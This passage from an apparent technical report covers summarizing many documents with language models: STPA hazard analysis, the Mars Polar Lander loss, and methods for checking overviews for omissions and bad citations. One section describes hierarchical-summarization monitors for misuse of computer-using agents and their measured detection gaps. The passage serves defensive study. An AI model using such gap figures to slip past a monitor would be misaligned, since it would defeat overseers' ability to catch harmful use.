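The error figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. METR gives no overall error rate, Kolesnikov counts false blame, Clio's 94 percent measures sorting, and Consult's scores measure agreement with people who had seen its answers. The costs also cover different work. The only cost estimate for Consult comes from a government page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, which reports that the tool was 400 times cheaper than existing methods in initial testing.

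| Project | Cost or time for the model's work | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation | About $400,000, or $300 per transcript | Selected passages and some of the agents' reports |
| Kolesnikov's postmortems | About 30 seconds per document | 10 to 20 percent of summaries, and the final report |
| Clio, by Tamkin and colleagues | $48.81 per 100,000 conversations | Suspicious groups, in safety work |
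| Consult, by Incubator for AI | 1/400 of the usual cost | The list of themes, and 87,738 responses in the test |

METR's cost per transcript was about 600,000 times Clio's cost per conversation. Much of the gap comes from length, since a transcript could contain millions of tokens and the agents reading it went through it many times. METR's questions were also harder, because its investigators needed to know why agents had acted and in what order, while Clio and Consult mostly sort short texts into groups that a program can count.

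Human review can cost far more than running the model. The median time to check one of Consult's answers was 19 seconds, so checking 70,738 responses at that speed would take about 370 hours. The UK government estimates that the transport department's tool saves 50 to 70 percent of the total cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. This is much less than the 400-fold reduction suggests, probably because the estimate includes the work that people still do. The government says officials will always review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses into them.

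## Dangers that exist only between components

METR's investigators and Zalando's engineers studied failures that had already happened. People who ask for an overview of a system often also want to know what could still go wrong, and sometimes no single component document contains the answer. An interaction hazard is a danger that arises from how components act on each other, even if each works as designed.

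The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that software has made hazards between components more common because it lets engineers build systems whose behavior nobody can fully anticipate.

### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the lander touched the ground, and it relied on sensors in the legs to detect touchdown.

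In Leveson and Thomas's account, unfolding the legs during the descent set off false signals in these sensors. Engineers expected such signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

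A test could have revealed the problem, but Graham Warwick reported at the time that engineers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly for the tests and that nobody repeated them with the right wiring.

The early shutdown is the most probable explanation, but nobody has proved it. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the official review board found compelling evidence for it but had no flight data to confirm it, and considered six other causes plausible.

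Leveson and Thomas use the case to ask which component failed. The official report, as Warwick describes it, blamed inadequate software design and testing, so one could say the software did. But the requirements didn't tell the program to ignore false signals from the legs. A model that summarized the software's documentation could therefore have correctly reported that the program met its requirements.

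### How STPA looks for such hazards

Traditional hazard analysis breaks a system into components, estimates how likely each one is to fail, and combines the results. Leveson and Thomas say this works under four conditions: the components operate independently, they behave the same alone as in the whole system, no feedback loops or other indirect interactions affect them, and analysts can examine interactions in pairs and add up the results. An object's weight meets these conditions, because each part weighs the same on its own. Hierarchical merging also combines separate descriptions, so it has similar trouble when the conditions don't hold.

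Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that starts from the whole system instead. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes STPA can help anticipate.

Analysts begin by listing losses and hazards. A loss involves something people value, such as a life or a mission. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions, such as a lander with its engines off high above the ground. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of which components control which others and the commands and feedback that pass between them. On the lander, the software controlled the engines and received feedback from the leg sensors.

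In the third step, they look for unsafe control actions by considering four ways each command could cause a hazard. The result for the command to shut down the engines might look like this.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the lander |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it. | The software leaves the engines running after landing. |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard. | The software shuts down the engines while the lander is still in the air. |
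| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The software shuts down the engines several seconds after landing. |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long. | This doesn't apply, because shutdown is a single command. |

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, a false touchdown signal could make the software shut down the engines in the air. Some scenarios start from a correct command. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that a hazard can also arise when a component doesn't carry out a command properly or doesn't respond as expected.

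With this procedure, analysts could have asked about false touchdown signals without first suspecting the legs. They would still have needed the fact about the legs to answer the question.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. They are promoting their own method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. STPA also produces a lot of material. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) that a system with 5 components and 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same ratio, a system with 1,000 components would have 16,000 unsafe control actions and 64,000 loss scenarios, which explains the interest in using language models.

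### Two facts in two documents

Suppose the lander's documentation is part of the 1,000-document collection from the earlier example. One document mentions that unfolding the legs briefly triggers the touchdown sensors. Another mentions that the landing software starts early to spread the processor's load. Each fact is a harmless detail in its own document, so the model may leave out the sensor detail when it summarizes the document about the legs. If it does, no later merge can connect the two facts.

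The 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2). If the program groups the documents at random and merges ten summaries at a time, most pairs don't come together until the last merge. By then, each fact has gone through three compression steps. If the model keeps each fact independently with probability p at each step, two facts both survive k steps with probability p²ᵏ. The table uses the average retention rate from the earlier calculation, 27 percent, and a much better rate of 90 percent.

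| Where the pair first shares a prompt | Pairs | Share of pairs | Earlier compression steps | Both facts survive at 27% | Both facts survive at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First merge | 4,500 | 0.9% | 1 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Second merge | 45,000 | 9.0% | 2 | 0.005 | 0.66 |
| Third merge | 450,000 | 90.1% | 3 | 0.0004 | 0.53 |

The lower rate is probably more realistic, and may even be too high, because these facts seem unimportant on their own. But even at 90 percent, almost half of the pairs in the last row are lost before any model call could connect them. In the last merge, the model then has to find the connection within 20,000 words of summaries. If it finds it half the time, the overall chance of success at the 90 percent rate is about 27 percent.

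The chances are lower still when a hazard depends on three facts. Explaining why testing hadn't revealed the lander's problem, for example, also requires the fact about the wiring. If the three documents are first combined at the last merge, the probability that all three facts reach it is 0.39 at the higher rate and less than 0.00001 at the lower one.

These figures may be too pessimistic. If the model ranked facts the same way every time, only the first step would matter, and a pair would survive with a probability of 0.07 or 0.81 wherever its documents came together. Documents about related components are also often stored next to each other, so they would share a prompt sooner than if they were grouped at random.

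With incremental updating, only the earlier of the two facts has to survive, though possibly through hundreds of rewrites.

### Tests of language models on STPA

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes an early experiment in which a model looked for unsafe control actions and their causes in a simple water heater, and two experienced analysts assessed its answers. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, less than half of the output was correct.

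Later results were more encouraging. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) found models effective at working through a checklist of ways a command can go wrong, but didn't measure the quality of the answers on a large scale.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook. The model received a diagram of the control structure, lists of losses and hazards, and some examples. It generated 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and people familiar with STPA rated them all.

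| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The result for loss scenarios is less impressive than it looks because the list of hazards included some from other systems in the handbook, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. The raters still marked all 22 as correct and useful, including one about a satellite communication error. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these ratings because a loss scenario doesn't have to involve a specific command, but someone analyzing aircraft brakes has no use for a scenario about a satellite. Without the 22, the model produced 27 useful scenarios.

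The paper's first five scenarios are also mostly about component failures, such as an autopilot malfunction or a structural wing failure, which older methods already cover. The unsafe control actions, such as a controller applying the brakes during takeoff, were better examples of what STPA is for.

The ratings measured how many of the model's answers were good, but not how many hazards it missed. The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o may have seen the example in training.

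In a smaller part of the study, the model read 75 hazard-loss pairs from five systems and decided whether each hazard could lead to the loss it was paired with. It found every link that the handbook listed among these pairs and proposed others, some of which the researchers consider correct. Models may therefore be good at connecting two statements once both are in the same prompt, although most of these links were fairly obvious, such as one between radiation exposure and injury.

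### A self-checking analysis

A model may also skip part of a long checklist. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having ordinary code create the checklist. The model reads a description of the system and writes the losses, hazards and control structure. The code then creates four slots for every command, one for each way it can be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

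Code also checks the finished analysis for problems such as vague wording, safety standards that may not exist, and missing confidence levels. If it finds errors, it blocks the final PDF unless an engineer gives a written reason to override it. These checks can find a badly written safety rule, but not a hazard the model missed.

The researchers tried five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, and GPT-4o listed 45. Since every command gets the same four slots, much of this difference probably comes from how many commands each model listed. We can't tell whether the longer lists were better, because no safety experts scored the analyses.

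The slots can also hide a failure. DeepSeek V3 gave cut-off answers for eight of them, and the program recorded these as not applicable. The program logged what had happened, but someone who saw only the finished analysis might assume that the model had considered those cases and found no danger.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied the method to their own tool and to an assistant that reviews software changes. The description of the assistant didn't mention audit logs or malicious instructions hidden in submitted code. Together, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 still wrote safety rules on all eight topics the researchers were looking for, including these two.

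The prompt already contained general rules on all eight topics, and the models might not have found the hazards without them, so this result is not strong evidence that models can find hazards nobody has pointed out. The models could evidently tell where the rules applied, because analyses of the braking system almost never raised these topics, even with the same rules in the prompt.

### From one description to many documents

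All of these tests gave the model a single account of the system, with its main components or commands already identified. A model with 1,000 component documents would first have to produce such an account, and could lose the two facts about the lander in the process. A good result on STPA therefore doesn't show that a model could find the same hazards in scattered documents.

One of Tetteh and colleagues' experiments shows how much a hazard analysis depends on the system's description. They described their tool in 66, 227 and 490 words without changing its components. The shortest description left out a step in which the program compares several models' answers, and the analysis raised no hazard about that step. The output gave no indication that part of the system was missing.

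Analysis based on the longest description identified hazards on all eight topics, compared with four for the shortest and three for the middle one. The score only checks for certain keywords, so part of this difference may come from longer descriptions producing longer analyses.

The test of models on Cochrane reviews is closer to the problem of scattered documents, since some of the answers had no support in any single study. But the models were given all the studies and a specific question, so they didn't have to decide which minor details to keep.

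Researchers could test this directly by adapting the method of Summary of a Haystack. They would plant pairs of facts that are harmless separately but dangerous together, with each fact in only one document. A model would then write an overview without being told what to look for. The researchers would check every intermediate summary for both facts to find where a hazard disappeared. Other document collections would contain only one fact from each pair, so that a model couldn't score well by reporting danger everywhere.

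### Patterns that appear when texts are combined

Combining documents can also reveal things that nobody noticed when reading them separately. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson connected two separate sets of medical papers. Papers on Raynaud's disease, which reduces blood flow to the fingers and toes, described patients whose blood was unusually thick. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less thick. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with the disease. Researchers now call this approach literature-based discovery.

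Swanson's example and the lander's problem each involve two facts that share a middle term, which is the thickness of blood for Swanson and the touchdown sensors for the lander. A program that lists every document mentioning the same sensor could bring the lander's two facts together. But the effect of fish oil on blood was probably prominent in the papers Swanson read, while the signals from the legs would be a minor detail in a document about legs, so a summarizer is more likely to leave out the signals.

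Anthropic has used hierarchical merging to find misuse that no single record shows. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which monitors customers who have Claude operate a computer. When a customer asks Claude to click a button, that one click looks the same whether the customer is testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

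The system first condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens covering details such as the user's intent and any real-world results. It then puts hundreds of these summaries, usually all from the same user, into one prompt and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions so that staff can check them.

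Reviewers who compared the short summaries with the original interactions rated 96 percent of the summaries as accurate enough to judge whether the use was harmful and 98 percent as complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically covered. Sumers and colleagues say the reports on overall patterns were highly reliable in practice, but that their quality is harder to measure, and they give no figure for it.

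*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same approach on 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or secretly copying files. Models that monitored the agents step by step usually detected 65 to 85 percent of the tasks. Summarizing first and then combining the summaries improved detection by up to 13 percent, which is only about five to seven more tasks. The gain was larger for the newer of the two monitoring models.

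Tian and colleagues still consider monitoring unreliable. They measured detection only on harmful tasks and reported no false-alarm rate, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. Many of the tasks were also harmful as single requests, so the gain may come partly from the summaries being easier to judge than long lists of commands.

These results are promising for patterns made of many similar events. If a click farm produced 500 interactions and the model kept the relevant detail in only 27 percent of its summaries, about 135 summaries would still mention the clicks, which is enough to show a pattern. The lander's two facts each appear once, so losing either one hides the hazard. Grouping is also easier for Anthropic's system, because it has a record of which interactions belong to the same user, while nobody has labeled the two lander documents as belonging together.

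### Keeping assumptions and interfaces

One remedy is to have the model fill in a form before summarizing each document, listing what the component receives from other components, what it sends them, when it operates and what it assumes. For the lander, the form for the legs would include the false signals, and the form for the software would include its early start and its reliance on the sensors.

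The forms could be short enough to make the merges unnecessary. Five entries of 15 words for each of 1,000 documents come to 75,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens, which would fit in a single prompt for many current models. Each fact would go through only one step before the model could connect it with any other. If that step kept 90 percent of the relevant facts, a pair would have an 81 percent chance of being kept, compared with 53 percent for most pairs under ordinary merging.

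The step might keep far fewer pairs. In Zabaleta and Lin's test on scientific papers, the strongest models recovered only 25 percent of the limitations that researchers had marked. At that rate, both limitations in a pair would survive about 6 percent of the time. Creating the fields with code, as Tetteh and colleagues do, would at least prevent the model from skipping a field unnoticed.

The form also can't preserve an assumption that nobody wrote down. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental-car company that installed an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries in Washington state, the device disabled them as the ferries moved, and the ferries came to a standstill until tow trucks removed the cars. The device's designers presumably didn't think to write down their assumption that a parked car stays still. The ferry's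 documents would have belonged to a different organization, so an overview of the rental company's systems would not have included them either.

### Grouping documents by dependency

If a program puts documents about connected components into the same first merge, each of the two facts has to survive only the first summary. At 27 percent retention, the chance that both facts reach the merge rises from 0.0004 to 0.07, and at 90 percent it rises from 0.53 to 0.81. This requires no extra model calls if the program already has data on the connections.

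The first groups can't include all the connections, though. If each of the 1,000 components interacts with 20 others, the system has 10,000 connections, but 100 groups of ten contain only 4,500 pairs. At least 55 percent of the connections would therefore be left for a later merge. Putting some documents in several groups would reduce that share but would require more model calls.

The bigger weakness is that grouping works only for connections that someone has recorded. A dependency graph like CodeWiki's comes from source code, so it would not contain the lander's legs and might not show that the landing software started early because of the load on the processor. Random grouping has a small advantage here, because repeated runs with different groups would occasionally bring together documents that nobody thought were related.

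### Returning to the source with a question

The original documents still contain the facts that a summary leaves out. Someone who asks "What could trigger the touchdown sensors before landing?" can search those documents directly, so it no longer matters how many times a model has summarized them.

The hard part is knowing what to ask, as it is for the coordinator in SPD-RAG. STPA helps because code can turn every command in the control structure into a set of questions, including some about hazards nobody suspects.

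Checking the 16,000 possible unsafe control actions would also take much less work than comparing every document with every other. At 2,000 words per document, a model would have to read about two billion words to make all 499,500 comparisons. If 1 percent of the checks produced a false alarm under either method, people would have to review about 5,000 false alarms from the document comparisons and 160 from the control actions. Comparing documents in pairs would also miss hazards that depend on facts from three separate documents.

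The code can still generate questions only about what the control structure includes, so it would miss the touchdown sensors if they were left out. A company could therefore build the control structure from the inputs and outputs listed in the forms, then use the resulting questions to search the original documents. Neither Raeisdanaei and colleagues nor Tetteh and colleagues tested a process like this. It should be much better than ordinary merging at finding a hazard like the lander's, but it wouldn't prevent the rental cars from getting stuck on the ferry.

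## How an overview can be checked against its sources

A reviewer can find hallucinations by splitting the overview into single claims and looking for support for each one in the component documents. To find omissions, she can list the important facts in those documents and check whether the overview includes them.

### Claim precision and weighted coverage

The score for the first direction is claim precision:

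claim precision = supported claims ÷ claims checked

Suppose an overview of a company's software makes ten claims, and the reviewer finds support for nine. The tenth is the false claim from the billing example, that two services check permissions independently. Claim precision is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9.

For the second direction, she gives each important fact a weight according to how much the reader needs it.

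| Important fact in the documents | Weight | In the overview? |
|---|---|---|
| The billing service relies on the login service to check permissions. | 5 | No |
| Thirty modules depend on an unreliable database. | 5 | No |
| The payment system has a backup server. | 3 | Yes |
| Customers can pay in four currencies. | 2 | Yes |
| The company releases new code every week. | 1 | Yes |

weighted coverage = total weight of the facts in the overview ÷ total weight of all listed facts

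The weighted score here is 6 ÷ 16, or about 0.38. Without weights it would be 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, because each of the two missing facts would count no more than the release schedule.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, scored the same summaries for faithfulness to the source and for coverage of its key facts. In English, summaries by the three commercial models from 2024 scored 86 to 89 percent for faithfulness but included only 50 to 55 percent of the key facts. Someone who checked only faithfulness would have thought these summaries were quite good.

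The human annotators agreed more about whether a summary included a key fact (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether a sentence contained an error (0.58). Omissions are therefore fairly easy to find once there is a list of key facts. In this study, GPT-4o proposed the list and three models voted on it, so a fact that models tend to undervalue could be missing from both the summary and the list.

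### What a random sample can prove

Sampling works well for checking an overview's claims against its sources. If 5 percent of the claims were false, the chance that 60 randomly chosen claims would all be correct is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. A reviewer who finds no errors in 60 such claims can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 5 percent.

If a random sample of 60 claims from an overview of 200 contains no false ones, the overview could still contain eight. If only one claim is false, the sample has a 30 percent chance of including it. For an overview of this length, it may be better to check all 200 claims, starting with those that would do the most harm if wrong.

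In the other direction, from the sources to the overview, a random sample is almost useless for checking rare facts. Suppose 20 of the 40,000 facts in the 1,000-document example are critical. A random sample of 200 facts contains 0.1 critical facts on average, and about nine samples in ten contain none. The reviewer would have to draw roughly 5,600 facts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one critical fact, and she would then know only whether the overview contains that fact.

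Checking a random sample of the source can reveal that much of it was left out, which is how METR's investigators found that they were missing most of the relevant transcripts. To find a few critical omissions, the reviewer first needs a way to rank the source facts by importance.

### Learning what doctors include

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) presents such a ranking, built for hospital records. It cites an evaluation by Kahl and others in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-written chart summaries.

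OmitEHR learns which sentences in patient notes matter from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. The researchers had GPT-5-mini label whether the doctor's summary reflected each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, then trained a small model to predict these labels. For a new patient, the small model ranks every sentence in the notes, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100. The program reports any that the summary leaves out as possible omissions.

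Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence. The doctors did not know which method had produced which list.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that at least one doctor confirmed | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| Candidates that both doctors confirmed | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
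| Confirmed omissions per summary (at least one doctor) | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Summaries with an omission that both doctors confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Screening a summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on which model checked coverage. Having a language model rate every sentence cost about six times as much. Labeling the training data added a one-time cost of $678.

OmitEHR ranked sentences only slightly better than GPT-5-mini did. Given a sentence that the doctor's summary reflected and one that it didn't, OmitEHR ranked the first higher 83 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5-mini. Those figures rely on GPT-5-mini's own labels. On 300 sentences that clinicians labeled, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, at 86 percent compared with 82 percent for OmitEHR, but the difference was not significant. The doctors' review is therefore stronger evidence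 for OmitEHR, though it covered only 25 patients.

The review also doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed. To find out, doctors would have had to read whole records, about 580 sentences each. OmitEHR can report omissions only from the 100 sentences it ranks highest, and on average those included about half of the sentences that the doctors' summaries reflected. Many records have more than 100 such sentences, so even a perfect ranking would have missed some.

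In effect, OmitEHR treats a fact as important if doctors have usually included facts like it. This is more realistic than a model's guess about importance, but it also copies the doctors' habits, so the program will learn to rank a warning low if they rarely mention it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors' summaries may not contain everything important. To use this method, a software company would need many overviews written by people who knew its systems, and most companies don't have them.

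### How often citations support their claims

A provenance link points from a statement in the overview to the source passage that is meant to support it, which makes the statement much faster to check. Most of the evidence on whether such links are correct comes from deep research systems, which search the web and write a report with citations.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. Among the 11 leading commercial ones, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a few links and glances at the pages would overestimate how well they support the claims.

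Support fell when the researchers let two of the models make more searches and other tool calls.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

This is worrying for overviews, which may draw on far more documents. But the scores may be too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. An LLM judge also counted a claim as a failure when it was uncertain whether the page supported it.

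*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which 78 to 94 percent of citations were accurate, and a 2026 benchmark in which the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules, so the figures don't show a decline.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) scores an answer's citations in two ways, and the results can differ widely. Citation accuracy is the number of correct citations divided by all the citations in the answer. Thoroughness is the same number divided by all the correct citations the answer could have included. In the paper's worked example, four of seven citations are correct and ten correct ones were possible, so accuracy is 57 percent and thoroughness is 40 percent. Neither score detects source facts that the answer left out.

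*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces bad citations to the step that caused them. It covers three open-source systems in which some agents search and summarize, others write notes, and a main agent assembles the report. Of the sentences that needed a citation, 59 percent had adequate support in the best system, 29 percent in the second and 7 percent in the third.

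Agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In two systems, 1 and 15 percent of the sentences in these summaries had a problem, compared with 62 percent in a third system, whose search agent summarized several documents together. The systems use different models, so the number of documents may not be the only cause. But if hierarchical merging follows the same pattern, the links are likely to go wrong in the merges rather than in the first summaries.

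Many of these mistakes were lost or incomplete citations on true statements. Hallucinations made up about 31 percent of the errors in the best system's final reports and 95 percent in the weakest system's, where they were often precise statistics attached to sources that didn't contain them. The second system sometimes cited an agent's internal notes instead of a source. A reader checking such a citation in an overview could confirm only that one summary agrees with another.

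Hirsch and colleagues then gave the best system's main agent short extracts from the sources in place of the other agents' notes. The share of sentences with adequate support rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent, and the share of correct citations rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. The gain in support is uncertain because the standard errors are three to four points. Report quality hardly changed, whereas replacing summaries with source passages had made merged book summaries much less useful. Telling the agent not to use uncited information worked about as well as giving it extracts.

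### Finding evidence and understanding it

A correct link takes the reviewer to the evidence, but the reviewer still has to interpret it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that review coding agents' work can find the relevant evidence and explain what it means.

In one test, SilentSwap, the researchers made five changes to a program so that it no longer matched its documentation but still passed its existing tests. The reviewing model had to locate and explain the changes. In another test, FeedbackTrace, the model read the record of a real session up to the point where the user objected, and had to identify the decision the user should have been asked about.

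Eight models did these tasks with the raw material and again with a graph. Ordinary code builds the graph. It groups the evidence by activity, links related groups and keeps a pointer to every original line. The graph improved most scores. On SilentSwap, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, but its score for explaining the changes stayed at 0.60.

In a few cases, the model found more of the evidence but interpreted it slightly worse. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Terra cited a correct piece of evidence in 58 percent of FeedbackTrace sessions, up from 54 percent without it, but its score for describing the decision fell from 0.513 to 0.508. A drop that small could be chance. There is stronger evidence that better retrieval often improved understanding little or not at all.

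Sun and colleagues also examined the failures of three models. In the two tests on code, the model's input already contained the necessary evidence in 69 to 81 percent of failures. In FeedbackTrace it always did, because that test supplies the whole record from the start. A tool that places the right passage next to each claim in an overview would therefore prevent only some of the mistakes.

Some models also raised too many alarms. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 percent of the FeedbackTrace sessions that needed the user's attention and 84 percent of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged 54 percent and 16 percent, respectively. Luna's warnings distinguish so poorly between the two groups that a busy reviewer would probably start to ignore them.

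### How reliable LLM judges are

Most of these measurements depend on LLM judges, and so would any routine check of long overviews. Two of the studies compared their LLM judge's judgments with people's. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a kappa of 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge's task | Judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Classify citation errors (Hirsch and colleagues, 50 sentences) | 76% the same, kappa 0.62 | kappa 0.71 |
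| Decide whether a summary reflects a source sentence (Lin and colleagues, 300 sentences) | 69 to 71% the same, kappa 0.41 to 0.45 | 81% the same, kappa 0.65 |

Some of the disagreement comes from hard cases. In Lin and colleagues' sample, the judge and the two clinicians did not all agree on 115 sentences. Another annotator reviewed those sentences and sided with the judge on 61.

A judge that is right most of the time can still give a misleading error rate. Suppose 10 of an overview's 200 claims are false, and the judge catches 90 percent of false claims but also flags 10 percent of true ones. It will flag 9 false claims and 19 true ones, so the overview will seem to have an error rate of 14 percent instead of 5. A company that has measured both rates on claims checked by people can correct the figure:

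true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.05. The correction works only if the judge does about as well on the new overview as it did on the claims that people checked.

A judge model may overlook omissions if it shares the summarizer's blind spots. If both models give little weight to a certain kind of warning, the summarizer will omit it and the judge will not flag the omission. Min and colleagues found that models were systematically biased when they scored their own summaries.

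Using a judge from another company should reduce favoritism, but judges can differ a lot. Sun and colleagues had GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max score every answer. In 40 of 48 comparisons, the two agreed on whether the graph had helped. But when GLM-5.3, a close relative of GLM-5.2, had to locate changed code without the graph, GLM-5.2 scored it 0.65 and Qwen3.7-Max scored it 0.38. GLM-5.2 also scored most other models higher than Qwen3.7-Max did on this measure, so the gap may not be favoritism.

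### Planting known interactions

Checking in either direction misses an interaction hazard that the overview omits. Suppose an overview of the Mars lander says that unfolding the legs triggers the touchdown sensors and that the landing software starts early. The documents support both claims and the overview includes both facts, so precision and coverage are perfect. But the overview omits the resulting danger, that the engines could shut down in the air, and a reviewer wouldn't have it on the list because no component document mentions it.

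The decision-flip rate compares decisions made from the overview with decisions made from the full documents. Such a comparison could reveal the gap only if someone notices the hazard in the full documents.

A company can instead plant pairs of facts and measure how often its own process finds the danger, as in the test suggested earlier for hazards like the lander's. SilentSwap is a useful model for this, although its changes don't interact. Sun and colleagues confirmed that each change had the intended effect both alone and alongside the other four.

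Suppose the testers add two facts to a copy of the 1,000 documents, each in a different document. The first is that the backup tool skips any file that another program has open. The second is that the billing database always keeps its file open.

| Facts in the documents | Does the tool back up the billing data? | Correct overview |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | No warning |
| Only the tool skips open files | Yes | No warning |
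| Only the billing file is always open | Yes | No warning |
| Both | No | Warns that billing has no backup |

Before the test, engineers would check that the middle column is correct, since another document might mention a second backup. The company would then run its normal process on all four versions.

The intermediate summaries show what to fix. If one of the facts is missing from the first summary, the model needs better instructions about what to keep. If both reached the last merge and the overview still has no warning, the model failed to connect them, and keeping more facts won't help.

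Testing with one planted pair gives little evidence of how often the process finds hazards. If it finds 14 of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 percent, and if it finds 70 of 100, from 60 to 79 percent. If it finds all 60 of 60, the earlier calculation puts its miss rate below about 5 percent, but only for hazards like the planted ones. The testers may also have written the planted facts more clearly than an engineer would in passing, and they can plant only the kinds of hazard they have thought of.
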